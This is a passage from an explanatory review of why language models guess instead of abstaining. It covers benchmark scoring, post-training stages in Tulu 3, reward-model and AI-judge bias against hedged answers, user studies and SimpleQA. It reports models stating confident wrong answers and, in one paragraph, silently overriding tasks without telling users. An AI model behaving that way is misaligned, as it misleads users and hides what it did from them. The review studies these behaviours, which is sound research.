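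The result depends on the size of the penalty, however. With a penalty of 9 on the new test, guessing would lose 120 points, and the cautious model would score higher overall. A single strict test could outweigh many lenient ones if developers and the press gave it equal weight. The authors doubt that they would, citing the 2025 *AI Index*, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction" among AI researchers.

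Kalai and colleagues therefore want the dominant benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, and they suggest stating a confidence threshold in the questions. In a plain-language companion piece, they add that this would encourage developers to adopt existing methods for reducing hallucination. These methods are less attractive while using them lowers a model's scores.

There is some evidence against the claim that the main tests have to change first. Ravikumar, who supports the reform, concedes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining through post-training aimed at honesty, without any change to the main benchmarks. The companion to the paper also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, though developers were still competing on leaderboards with right-or-wrong grading when OpenAI trained it.

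Ravikumar replies that the gains are partial. He cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models. He also offers a conjecture to test, that honesty training fails on questions where a model is confident in a wrong answer. On this evidence, changing the main tests would remove one obstacle of uncertain size.

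### Can a model know when to abstain?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more basic objection to the OpenAI authors' argument. They argue that better grading can't help if models can't tell when they don't know something.

Their argument concerns the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer always computes the next word, and they say it has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how often patterns occur in text, so a high probability means a phrase is common, not that it is true. Where the training text is thin, the model gets a weak signal about what comes next but nothing that marks the information as missing, so it fills the gap with something plausible. Rewarding abstention would only teach it to produce the words "I don't know" in situations like those in its training. They conclude that only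 an outside system that checks facts can stop hallucination.

The claim that a transformer can't withhold an answer is weak. "I don't know" is a string of words like any other, and Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves acknowledge that a model can learn when to produce it. The important question is whether the model can learn to produce it at the right times.

A model can do that without understanding its own ignorance, as long as it has some quantity that tends to be lower when it is wrong. Thin coverage in the training text may provide one. A model that had learned Kalai's birthday, for example, would have given the same date each time, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different ones. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that detect hallucinations by looking for such inconsistencies, and others that found information about a model's accuracy in its internal activity.

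The objection is stronger for popular falsehoods. If many people have written the same false claim, a model may repeat it consistently and with high probability, and then neither signal will reveal the error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy errors from their training text, but their example of the unknown birthday is the easier case.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also rely on experiments. In the study behind the rebuttal, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built a program that picks out the factual claims in a model's answer and checks them against a structured database. If a claim fails, the program replaces the answer with an abstention. They tested it on questions about American rivers and about philosophers:

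- Training a model on the relevant facts reduced its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%.
- Training a model to abstain on questions beyond its knowledge gave an abstention precision of 56.7%, which they call barely better than chance.
- Letting a model look up relevant documents raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%.
- The checking program reached 89.1% accuracy, with perfect abstention precision and no false answers.

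These results are weaker evidence against Kalai and colleagues than the rebuttal suggests. The program succeeds because it has a database of the right answers for two narrow subjects, and the evaluation assumes that it extracts every claim perfectly. The program closely resembles the database that Kalai and colleagues use to show that hallucination is avoidable. The experiment also never varied the grading. The model with 56.7% precision learned from examples of abstention, not from rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, which a test of the incentive argument would require. Its poor result does show that abstaining well is hard to teach, at least with that method.

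Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI had already answered part of this objection in their companion piece, where they say that a model can need much less computation to know its limits than to be accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

This answers the claim that models can never know when to abstain. It is less helpful for the models people use, which know a little about almost everything and so resemble the second model in the example. The point that calibration takes little computation is also weaker than it seems, because a calibrated model, like the one Yona and colleagues describe, may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

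Experiments on small open models suggest that the models can give useful signals about whether their answers are correct, but make little use of them when deciding whether to abstain. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), asking each model in a fresh conversation whether its own earlier answer was correct. Skipping questions based on these responses would have lost about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 abstentions than the models' own choices did. Asking each model beforehand whether it knew the answer worked no better than the models' own choices, and Moon warns that such comparisons changed with the choice of grader.

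Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, gave them a confidence threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. They barely applied the threshold even though they had the information that Ackermann and Emanuilov say they lack, so missing self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models.

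None of this shows how much hallucination comes from grading and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally.

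## GPT-4 and Tulu 3: whether post-training makes models guess more

Observation 1 is about an ideal test-taker, so it can't show whether test scores influence training or whether training then makes real models guess more. Most researchers who study this have compared a model before and after a stage of post-training, which changes several things at once.

### How a test score can change a model

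Ravikumar describes two ways a benchmark can affect a model, training and selection, and they work differently. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several replies to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a mathematics problem. Two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". Under binary grading the average score is 0.25, so each right reply scores 0.75 above the average and each of the other six scores 0.25 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

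If all eight replies score zero, however, none differs from the average, so the scores don't push the model in any direction. A model that guesses a birthday at random would get at least one date right in only about 2% of groups of eight. This kind of reward therefore acts mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right. Experiments are needed to test whether the habit of answering then spreads to questions it almost never gets right.

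The other route is selection among models that are already trained. A developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best scores, so if guessing raises scores, the more cautious versions are not released. Ravikumar's proposed scoring reform targets selection, and would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. He treats product decisions, such as how cautious a medical assistant should be, as a separate matter that new benchmark scores would not settle. Selection is hard to study from outside because developers rarely publish the versions they reject.

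### Invented tool calls after training on school mathematics

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, ran the experiment that Ravikumar cites for the training route. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and saved copies during training. They gave each copy 296 requests that needed a software tool it didn't have, such as one for finding the current time in Park Forest Village. In a second set of 296 requests, the model had only an irrelevant tool. The correct response was to admit that the right tool was missing.

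Before training, the model invented a tool or its output on 34.8% of the first set and failed on 54.7% of the second. Both rates rose as the model got better at mathematics. Because the researchers changed the model themselves, this is better evidence that training caused the increases than a comparison of finished models would be.

However, the result doesn't show that the scoring rule was responsible. Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on tasks that did involve tools, using the same data and reward in two conditions. In one, the model had to write out its reasoning before acting, and in the other it acted directly. The rate of invented tools on the first set rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the reasoning step and to 90.2% with it. The researchers conclude that the reasoning step matters far more than reinforcement learning in general.

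That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the version that reasoned also learned its task much better. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28, so the reasoning version may have learned more of whatever the training rewarded. Neither version earned anything for abstaining, so the experiment can't show what a different grading rule would have done.

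### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed an early sign of the problem. Two plots compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on some of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less so after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human ratings. OpenAI acknowledged this loss of calibration.

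These observational plots compare one model before and after all of post-training, so they can't show which part of post-training caused the damage.

The plots also don't point to binary grading in particular, because almost any reward for good answers can have this effect. Suppose a model correctly gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it answers A and B in those proportions, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always answers A. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, so it no longer matches the true odds. Subtracting 1 point for each error would not prevent this, since always answering A would still earn 0.2 points on average, against 0.04 for mixing the two and 0 for abstaining. A penalty mainly changes which questions a model should answer, and plots of multiple-choice answers without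 an abstention option can't show that.

### Confident errors at each stage of Tulu 3

More detailed evidence comes from Tulu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. The institute released a copy of the model after each of three stages of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written examples of good replies.
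- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards replies that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics problems.

Only RLVR resembles binary grading, so the stages offer a rough way to separate its effect from the rest of post-training.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 at each stage on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 0.95. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the same stages of both that version and the 70-billion-parameter one on questions that have no proper answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information.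 They measured *abstention recall*, the share of such questions on which a model abstained or expressed clear doubt.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Abstention recall, 8 billion | Abstention recall, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
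| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, from 63 questions to 852. Part of the increase came from the final version giving confident answers, including right ones, about four times as often as the base model. Its confident answers were also about three times as likely to be wrong.

Confident errors rose by 3.55 percentage points in total, and RLVR added about one of those points. Nearly three quarters of the increase came from earlier stages, which don't grade answers as right or wrong. Each stage builds on the last, so we can't tell from these figures what RLVR would have done to a base model on its own, but binary rewards are unlikely to explain most of the change.

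Huang and colleagues also didn't measure whether models guess when they could abstain, which is what matters to Kalai and colleagues. Their prompt asked for "only the entity name", so even a model with no idea had to name something. In a separate test, they told a tuned Llama 3 model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. It abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, keeping only 65% of its correct answers while still making 94% of its confident errors.

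Some of the paper's figures conflict. The paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 base model (23, 38 and 63), and its tables are inconsistent about whether tuned models are more or less accurate than base models. Confident errors increase greatly after post-training whichever count is used, and the researchers also found an increase in four other pairs of base and tuned models.

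They also attribute most of the increase to changes inside the models rather than to the chat format people usually use with them, but their counts don't support this. When they removed the chat format from the questions, between about half and 85% of the increase disappeared across the three models. What remained was still four to fourteen times the base model's figure. The two causes are hard to separate because models also learn the chat format during post-training.

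### Abstaining more on unanswerable questions

On the questions in AbstentionBench, post-training seems to have made Tulu 3 more willing to abstain. Abstention recall rose from 0.44 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the larger one. RLVR was the only stage that lowered recall in both models, by two points and one point. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness teaches models to handle uncertain questions badly. The drop is small, though, and the language model they used to detect abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

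The overall gain may also be partly an artefact, because Tulu 3's training data include part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline, and AbstentionBench draws some of its test questions from another part. In the smaller model, abstention recall fell on questions with missing context, with a sharp drop during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few questions of that type.

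The two studies' results can both be true because the questions differ. Most of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench are ones nobody could answer, whereas every question Huang and colleagues used has an answer that the model may or may not have learned. A model can get better at recognizing a false premise and still be overconfident in its memory. The argument about guessing mostly concerns memory, as in the example of Kalai's birthday.

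Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger drop in models adapted for step-by-step reasoning. Abstention recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a reasoning version of it, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. Ravikumar cites this as a 24% drop, but it is an average of 24 percentage points, so the relative loss is larger. Both reasoning versions learned by imitating written reasoning, not from rewards for correct answers, so binary grading could have affected them only indirectly, through the models that wrote the examples.

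The same figures illustrate how selecting models by accuracy could favour guessing. The two reasoning versions were among the three most accurate of the 20 models, but close to the bottom for abstention. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked each of them over the model it came from, though this choice is hypothetical. Selection by accuracy needn't favour guessing, since Tulu 3 improved on both accuracy and abstention between the base model and the end of DPO.

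### Preference data and missing knowledge

DPO produced the largest rise in Tulu 3's confident errors, which Huang and colleagues attribute to DPO's loss function. The loss rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected replies. This incentive weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Even without knowledge of the relevant fact, the model can widen the gap by becoming more confident in the preferred words.

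To test this, they trained a Mistral model on the same preference pairs with and without a cap on the gap. The training used no benchmark scores. After eight passes through the data, the model made 2,409 confident errors without the cap and 1,559 with it. After one pass, the difference was only 39 errors, so the standard formula causes most of its harm in long training.

The choice of DPO pairs also matters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares ways of training Qwen3-4B on identical data and reports that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For trivia and mathematics questions, the rejected reply in each DPO pair was an empty string, so the training penalized not answering more directly than binary grading does.

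In Tulu 3's 70-billion-parameter version, DPO also removed signs of doubt. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines whether models do a task faithfully or override it without telling the user. On safety topics, faithful replies fell from 90.9% after SFT to 36.3% after DPO, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The researchers conclude that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the override visible. They tested whether models follow a task, not whether they recall facts, but the results show that a model can lose its caveats in a training stage that doesn't use right-or-wrong rewards.

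Training on preferences can also make models guess less. Yin and colleagues used DPO to teach their tool-using model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing. The rate at which it invented tools on the first set of requests fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, though its score on ordinary tool tasks fell too, from 0.45 to 0.34. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that training on preferences has reduced some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

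Confident errors quadrupled during SFT, and missing knowledge may explain part of that rise. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and others (2024), who found that training a model on facts new to it can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. A plausible reason is that the model learns to state things its earlier training doesn't support. Developers could cause this by choosing example replies that contain facts the model hasn't learned, whatever grading they use afterwards.

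### Inside models that answer when they should abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often express doubt while working through a question but then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch, in which a model's internal state reflects that a problem can't be solved but its reply doesn't indicate this.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every word it could begin with. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for a word that would begin an answer. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model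 then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had information about which questions they should decline. But it was still high enough to favour answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues then found that a median of 5.2% of each model's components drive the decision to answer or abstain. Those that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers of the network, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. By the time the later components act, the lean towards answering is often too strong for them to reverse. The researchers confirmed these roles by strengthening each group. Making the components that favour answering ten times stronger almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even when the others were made a thousand times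 stronger, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

This fits the idea that models have a built-in bias towards answering, but the same models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered from the information available. Such cases should be rare if post-training had simply taught them to guess whenever in doubt. Poor use of the available information explains both kinds of mistake better. A small program that the researchers trained to read the same components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, against 69% for the models' own leaning, and cut unnecessary abstentions to 13%.

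The researchers examined all ten models only after post-training, so the early lean towards answering could come from pretraining, preference data or rewards for correct answers. Repeating the analysis on each released stage of Tulu 3 would show when the lean appears, but isolating the effect of the scoring rule would still require training copies of the model under different rules.

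## How human raters and AI judges score answers that admit uncertainty

In much of post-training, developers train models on judgments of which reply is better, not on right-or-wrong marks. The DPO stage that produced Tulu 3's largest rise in confident errors is one example. These judgments come from human raters or from *AI judges*, language models that grade other models' replies. Either can give some credit to "I don't know", but whether that makes abstaining worthwhile depends on how they score a false answer.

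### WildBench's ten-point scale

Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues audited, only WildBench didn't use binary grading. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, describe how they selected 1,024 difficult requests from more than a million real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo acts as the judge and gives each reply a score from 1 to 10:

- 1–2: very poor, and makes no sense
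- 3–4: poor, and doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way
- 5–6: fair, but has problems such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing information
- 7–8: good, but could be better
- 9–10: perfect

Kalai and colleagues expect an "I don't know" to score 3 or 4, below a fair reply that contains hallucinations, because it doesn't help the user solve the problem. The published score subtracts 5 from each mark and doubles the result, so the "I don't know" would earn between −4 and −2, and the reply with hallucinations between 0 and 2.

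The formula for break-even confidence shows how strong this incentive could be. If each reply scores the middle of its band, an abstention gets 3.5, a partly false reply 5.5 and a perfect one 9.5, so the break-even is (3.5 − 5.5)/(9.5 − 5.5) = −0.5. Because this is negative, a model would score higher by answering even if it were certain to get something wrong, whereas under binary grading a model that is certain to be wrong gains nothing by answering.

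However, the 5–6 band is for replies that are useful despite their errors. If the user wants a single fact and the reply gets it wrong, the judge might give it 1 or 2. The break-even would then be (3.5 − 1.5)/(9.5 − 1.5) = 0.25, and a model that was less than 25% sure should abstain. Kalai and colleagues also inferred the score for "I don't know" from the wording of the scale, without running such replies past the judge. (The judge's prompt, as the appendix to "WildBench" prints it, even omits the "not" from the 3–4 band.)

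The judge must also detect a false statement before it can deduct marks for it. Its prompt contains the conversation, the reply and a checklist of five to ten questions for that task, but no reference answer. One task is to write an essay on the G20 summit with plenty of factual data. The six checklist questions that Lin and colleagues print for it include one on whether the essay has a significant amount of such data, but none on whether the data are correct. A model that left out figures it was unsure of could therefore lose marks.

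Lin and colleagues compared their benchmark's scores with votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous replies, and found a correlation of 0.95 for the top models. This is a sensible way to check whether a benchmark measures what users like. But if voters prefer confident answers, a benchmark that matches their votes will also tend to reward confidence.

### From preferences to rewards

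A reward model turns such preferences into numbers. Developers usually train it so that the gap between the scores of two replies, *r*(A) and *r*(B), matches how often raters prefer A to B:

probability that raters prefer A = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Suppose a user asks for an obscure person's birthday and raters compare two replies, "15 June" and "I don't know". They prefer a date to the abstention 90% of the time, unless they notice that the date is wrong, in which case they prefer it only 10% of the time. If the abstention has a reward of 0, a correct date gets ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The reward for a wrong date depends on how many errors the raters notice:

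| Wrong dates that raters notice | How often raters prefer a wrong date to "I don't know" | Reward for a wrong date | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | None, since all dates earn the same |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | Below 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 26% | −1.0 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.2 | 0.5 |

If raters notice half of the errors, a wrong date earns the same reward on average as an abstention, as in binary grading. If they notice fewer, a wrong date earns more. Even if they notice every error, guessing earns more on average than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, because raters like a correct date as much as they dislike a wrong one.

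The example also assumes the reward model can distinguish right dates from wrong ones. If it can't, it gives every date the same score, and the language model learns either to always name a date or to always abstain.

### Raters and assertive answers

Raters miss many errors, and they miss more when the writing sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less.

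One likely reason is that refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. Crowdworkers agreed more on whether a text was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). The study counted any reply along the lines of "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" as a refusal, so the result applies only loosely to a model that admits it doesn't know a fact.

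In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and collected ratings of 1,500 texts. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors overall, more so in assertive texts and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts.

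Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this can't show which causes which, since better texts may also sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive, because the models they compared also differed in other ways. They also found that Cohere's Command 52B was less assertive than other models of similar quality, so raters don't always require an assertive tone.

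The data used to train reward models contain a smaller bias against expressed doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with such phrases 9% less often than plain texts. They also chose texts with phrases of certainty slightly less often than plain texts.

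### Reward models and hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They used it to score the openings of replies to questions about capital cities. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, those that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and those that expressed doubt, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86.

By the formula above, a gap of 5.9 between the scores of plain and doubtful openings would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, a much stronger preference than the mild one in the data. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored openings without answers, which raters would not normally see. But it suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference in its training data.

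Newer reward models are also biased against hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a major leaderboard, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

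All five reward models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to drop the hedge whether or not its answer was right.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, each model preferred plain answers on the questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it got wrong. The models' results on a general test of reward models did not fall significantly. This shows that these reward models have some information about which answers deserve doubt, but their bias towards plain answers hides it.

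Training a model not to favour long answers can go too far. Fein and colleagues found that some of the newer models trained this way chose short wrong answers over long correct ones.

### AI judges and hedged answers

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested AI judges in the same way. In one test, the judge had to mark a reply right or wrong against a reference answer. In the other, it had to choose the correct reply from a pair. The researchers added common phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the replies without changing the answers. The table covers only correct replies. The first two columns of figures are for replies GPT-4 wrote, and in the last two the incorrect reply never had an added phrase.

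| Judge | Marked right, plain | Marked right, hedged | Chosen from a pair, plain | Chosen from a pair, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Most of the judges marked down hedged correct answers, though larger models generally did so less. GPT-4-turbo, the kind of model that judges WildBench, was among the least biased. When given a reference answer, it didn't penalize hedging in GPT-4's correct answers. It has no reference answer when it judges WildBench, so its result on pairs, a penalty of 6.6 percentage points for hedging, is a better guide to how it scores hedged answers there.

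Lee and colleagues also showed how this could distort a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's replies, it won only 22.8%. They hedged all of its replies. A well-calibrated model would hedge only those it was unsure of, so the loss in practice should be smaller.

Human judges in the same study weren't biased. Nine people marked replies against reference answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% on plain replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. These results seem to conflict with those of Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers had to check facts without an answer key. Raters can ignore tone when they have the right answer, but may otherwise take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. If so, giving raters reference answers would reduce this bias more than telling them to be fair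 to hedged replies.

Graders biased against admitted uncertainty can still reward vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that four reward models and several AI judges favored vague answers more than human raters did. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1931" gives a date and admits that it might be wrong, while "sometime in the early twentieth century, amid wider social change" hides the fact that the model doesn't know the date. A model trained on such judgments could learn to avoid errors by being vague, without admitting uncertainty.

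These tests of AI judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some biases have since shrunk. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the best-known bias, favouring a reply because of its position in the pair, has almost disappeared in 2026 judges. But the length of replies still biased all five 2026 language models in the study. Progress on one bias is therefore weak evidence of progress on another, and it is uncertain how strongly the newest judges are biased against hedging.

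### Would users leave an assistant that says "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in a September 2025 essay for The Conversation that users want confident answers to any question and would leave a chatbot that kept admitting uncertainty. He expected many to leave even if ChatGPT said it didn't know only 30% of the time. He added that having a model estimate its confidence takes more computing than having it guess, and that this would remain true however cheap computing became. If he is right, changing the benchmarks wouldn't help much, because developers would still have a business reason to prefer guessing.

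How often a model abstains depends on the confidence that developers require, so the reform won't necessarily lead to a 30% rate. But the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed that high rates are possible.

An experiment supports part of Xing's argument. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people in the United States rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were true and some were false, and most groups also saw either two or four refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The gap in satisfaction between false answers and refusals was roughly twice the gap between true and false answers.

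The basic refusal in this experiment was an abrupt "I'm unable to answer that question", which scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as not having found enough relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals. With four refusals, the score rose only to 1.4, which was not a significant improvement. Refusing some questions also didn't make people trust the system's other answers more.

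Average satisfaction was 3.21 when two of the 18 replies were refusals with reasons, and 3.38 when the system never refused. The difference was small and barely significant, so it doesn't suggest that users would leave in large numbers. The experiment couldn't measure that directly, because participants were paid to rate replies to questions they hadn't asked. A more important limitation for the argument about hallucination is that participants lost nothing by accepting a false answer.

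People with more at stake may be more willing to accept answers that admit uncertainty. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with users of AVA, an AI assistant for research on policy and development. For important work such as drafting policy, they generally preferred "I don't know" to a speculative answer. One said it was "half of the answer" they were looking for, but another would use Google instead if it happened too often. The sample was small and the users did specialist work, so the interviews are weak evidence about the general public.

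### When people pay for wrong answers

In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues penalized errors. Participants played 50 rounds of a quiz about capital cities with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each round, they saw Marvin's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Relying on a correct answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1 point, and looking it up scored 0. This is the same scale as the net score, but the user decides when to abstain. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would score 0 on average.

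In one version, Marvin sounded certain when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. Participants soon learned to use these signals and made the right choice 97% of the time. Expressions of doubt therefore helped people who were penalized for mistakes, even though expressing doubt lowers an answer's score in preference data. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because no real model's doubts are as reliable as Marvin's were in this version.

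Two other versions gave misleading signals five times in the first 20 rounds. When Marvin had expressed too much doubt about correct answers, participants recovered fully once its signals became accurate, and chose correctly 98% of the time. When it had expressed too much confidence in wrong answers, they chose correctly only 86% of the time in the later rounds. This goes against the idea that caution drives users away, although each version had only 25 participants and none could switch to another assistant.

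The participants also learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Chatbot users often don't get this feedback, and they may take an answer without a hedge as a confident one. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of Marvin's replies, about 90% relied on plain statements, as many as relied on statements that expressed certainty.

Without that kind of feedback, rewarding accuracy may not be enough to make people careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered six questions about films and could leave them blank or say they didn't know. Those who had AI advice were less willing to do so, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

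## SimpleQA, a factual test that counts abstentions separately from errors

On short factual questions with known answers, a grader can ignore a reply's tone, compare it with the right answer and count abstentions separately from errors. OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, SimpleQA, in late 2024, less than a year before Kalai and colleagues published their argument.

### How SimpleQA works

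OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the questions, and from the disagreements the researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, mostly because they were ambiguous or had more than one right answer.

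The questions are deliberately hard. Trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore useful for comparing models, but much higher than a chatbot's error rate on everyday questions.

A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
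- *Incorrect*: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- *Not attempted*: the reply doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader about two. Hedging doesn't affect the grade, so "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure" gets the same grade as "1931". SimpleQA therefore avoids the bias against hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, but a model gets no credit for expressing doubt unless it declines to answer.

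### The F-score and guessing

Wei and colleagues summarize the grades in two percentages. *Overall correct*, or ordinary accuracy, is the share of all questions the model gets right. *Correct given attempted* is the share of its attempts that are right. Neither is enough alone, because a model can raise the first by guessing and the second by answering only the one question it is surest of.

The *F-score* combines them as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. If a model gets *c* questions right and *i* wrong and doesn't attempt *n*, then

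F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempts right can reach the same score by answering only about 19% of all questions correctly.

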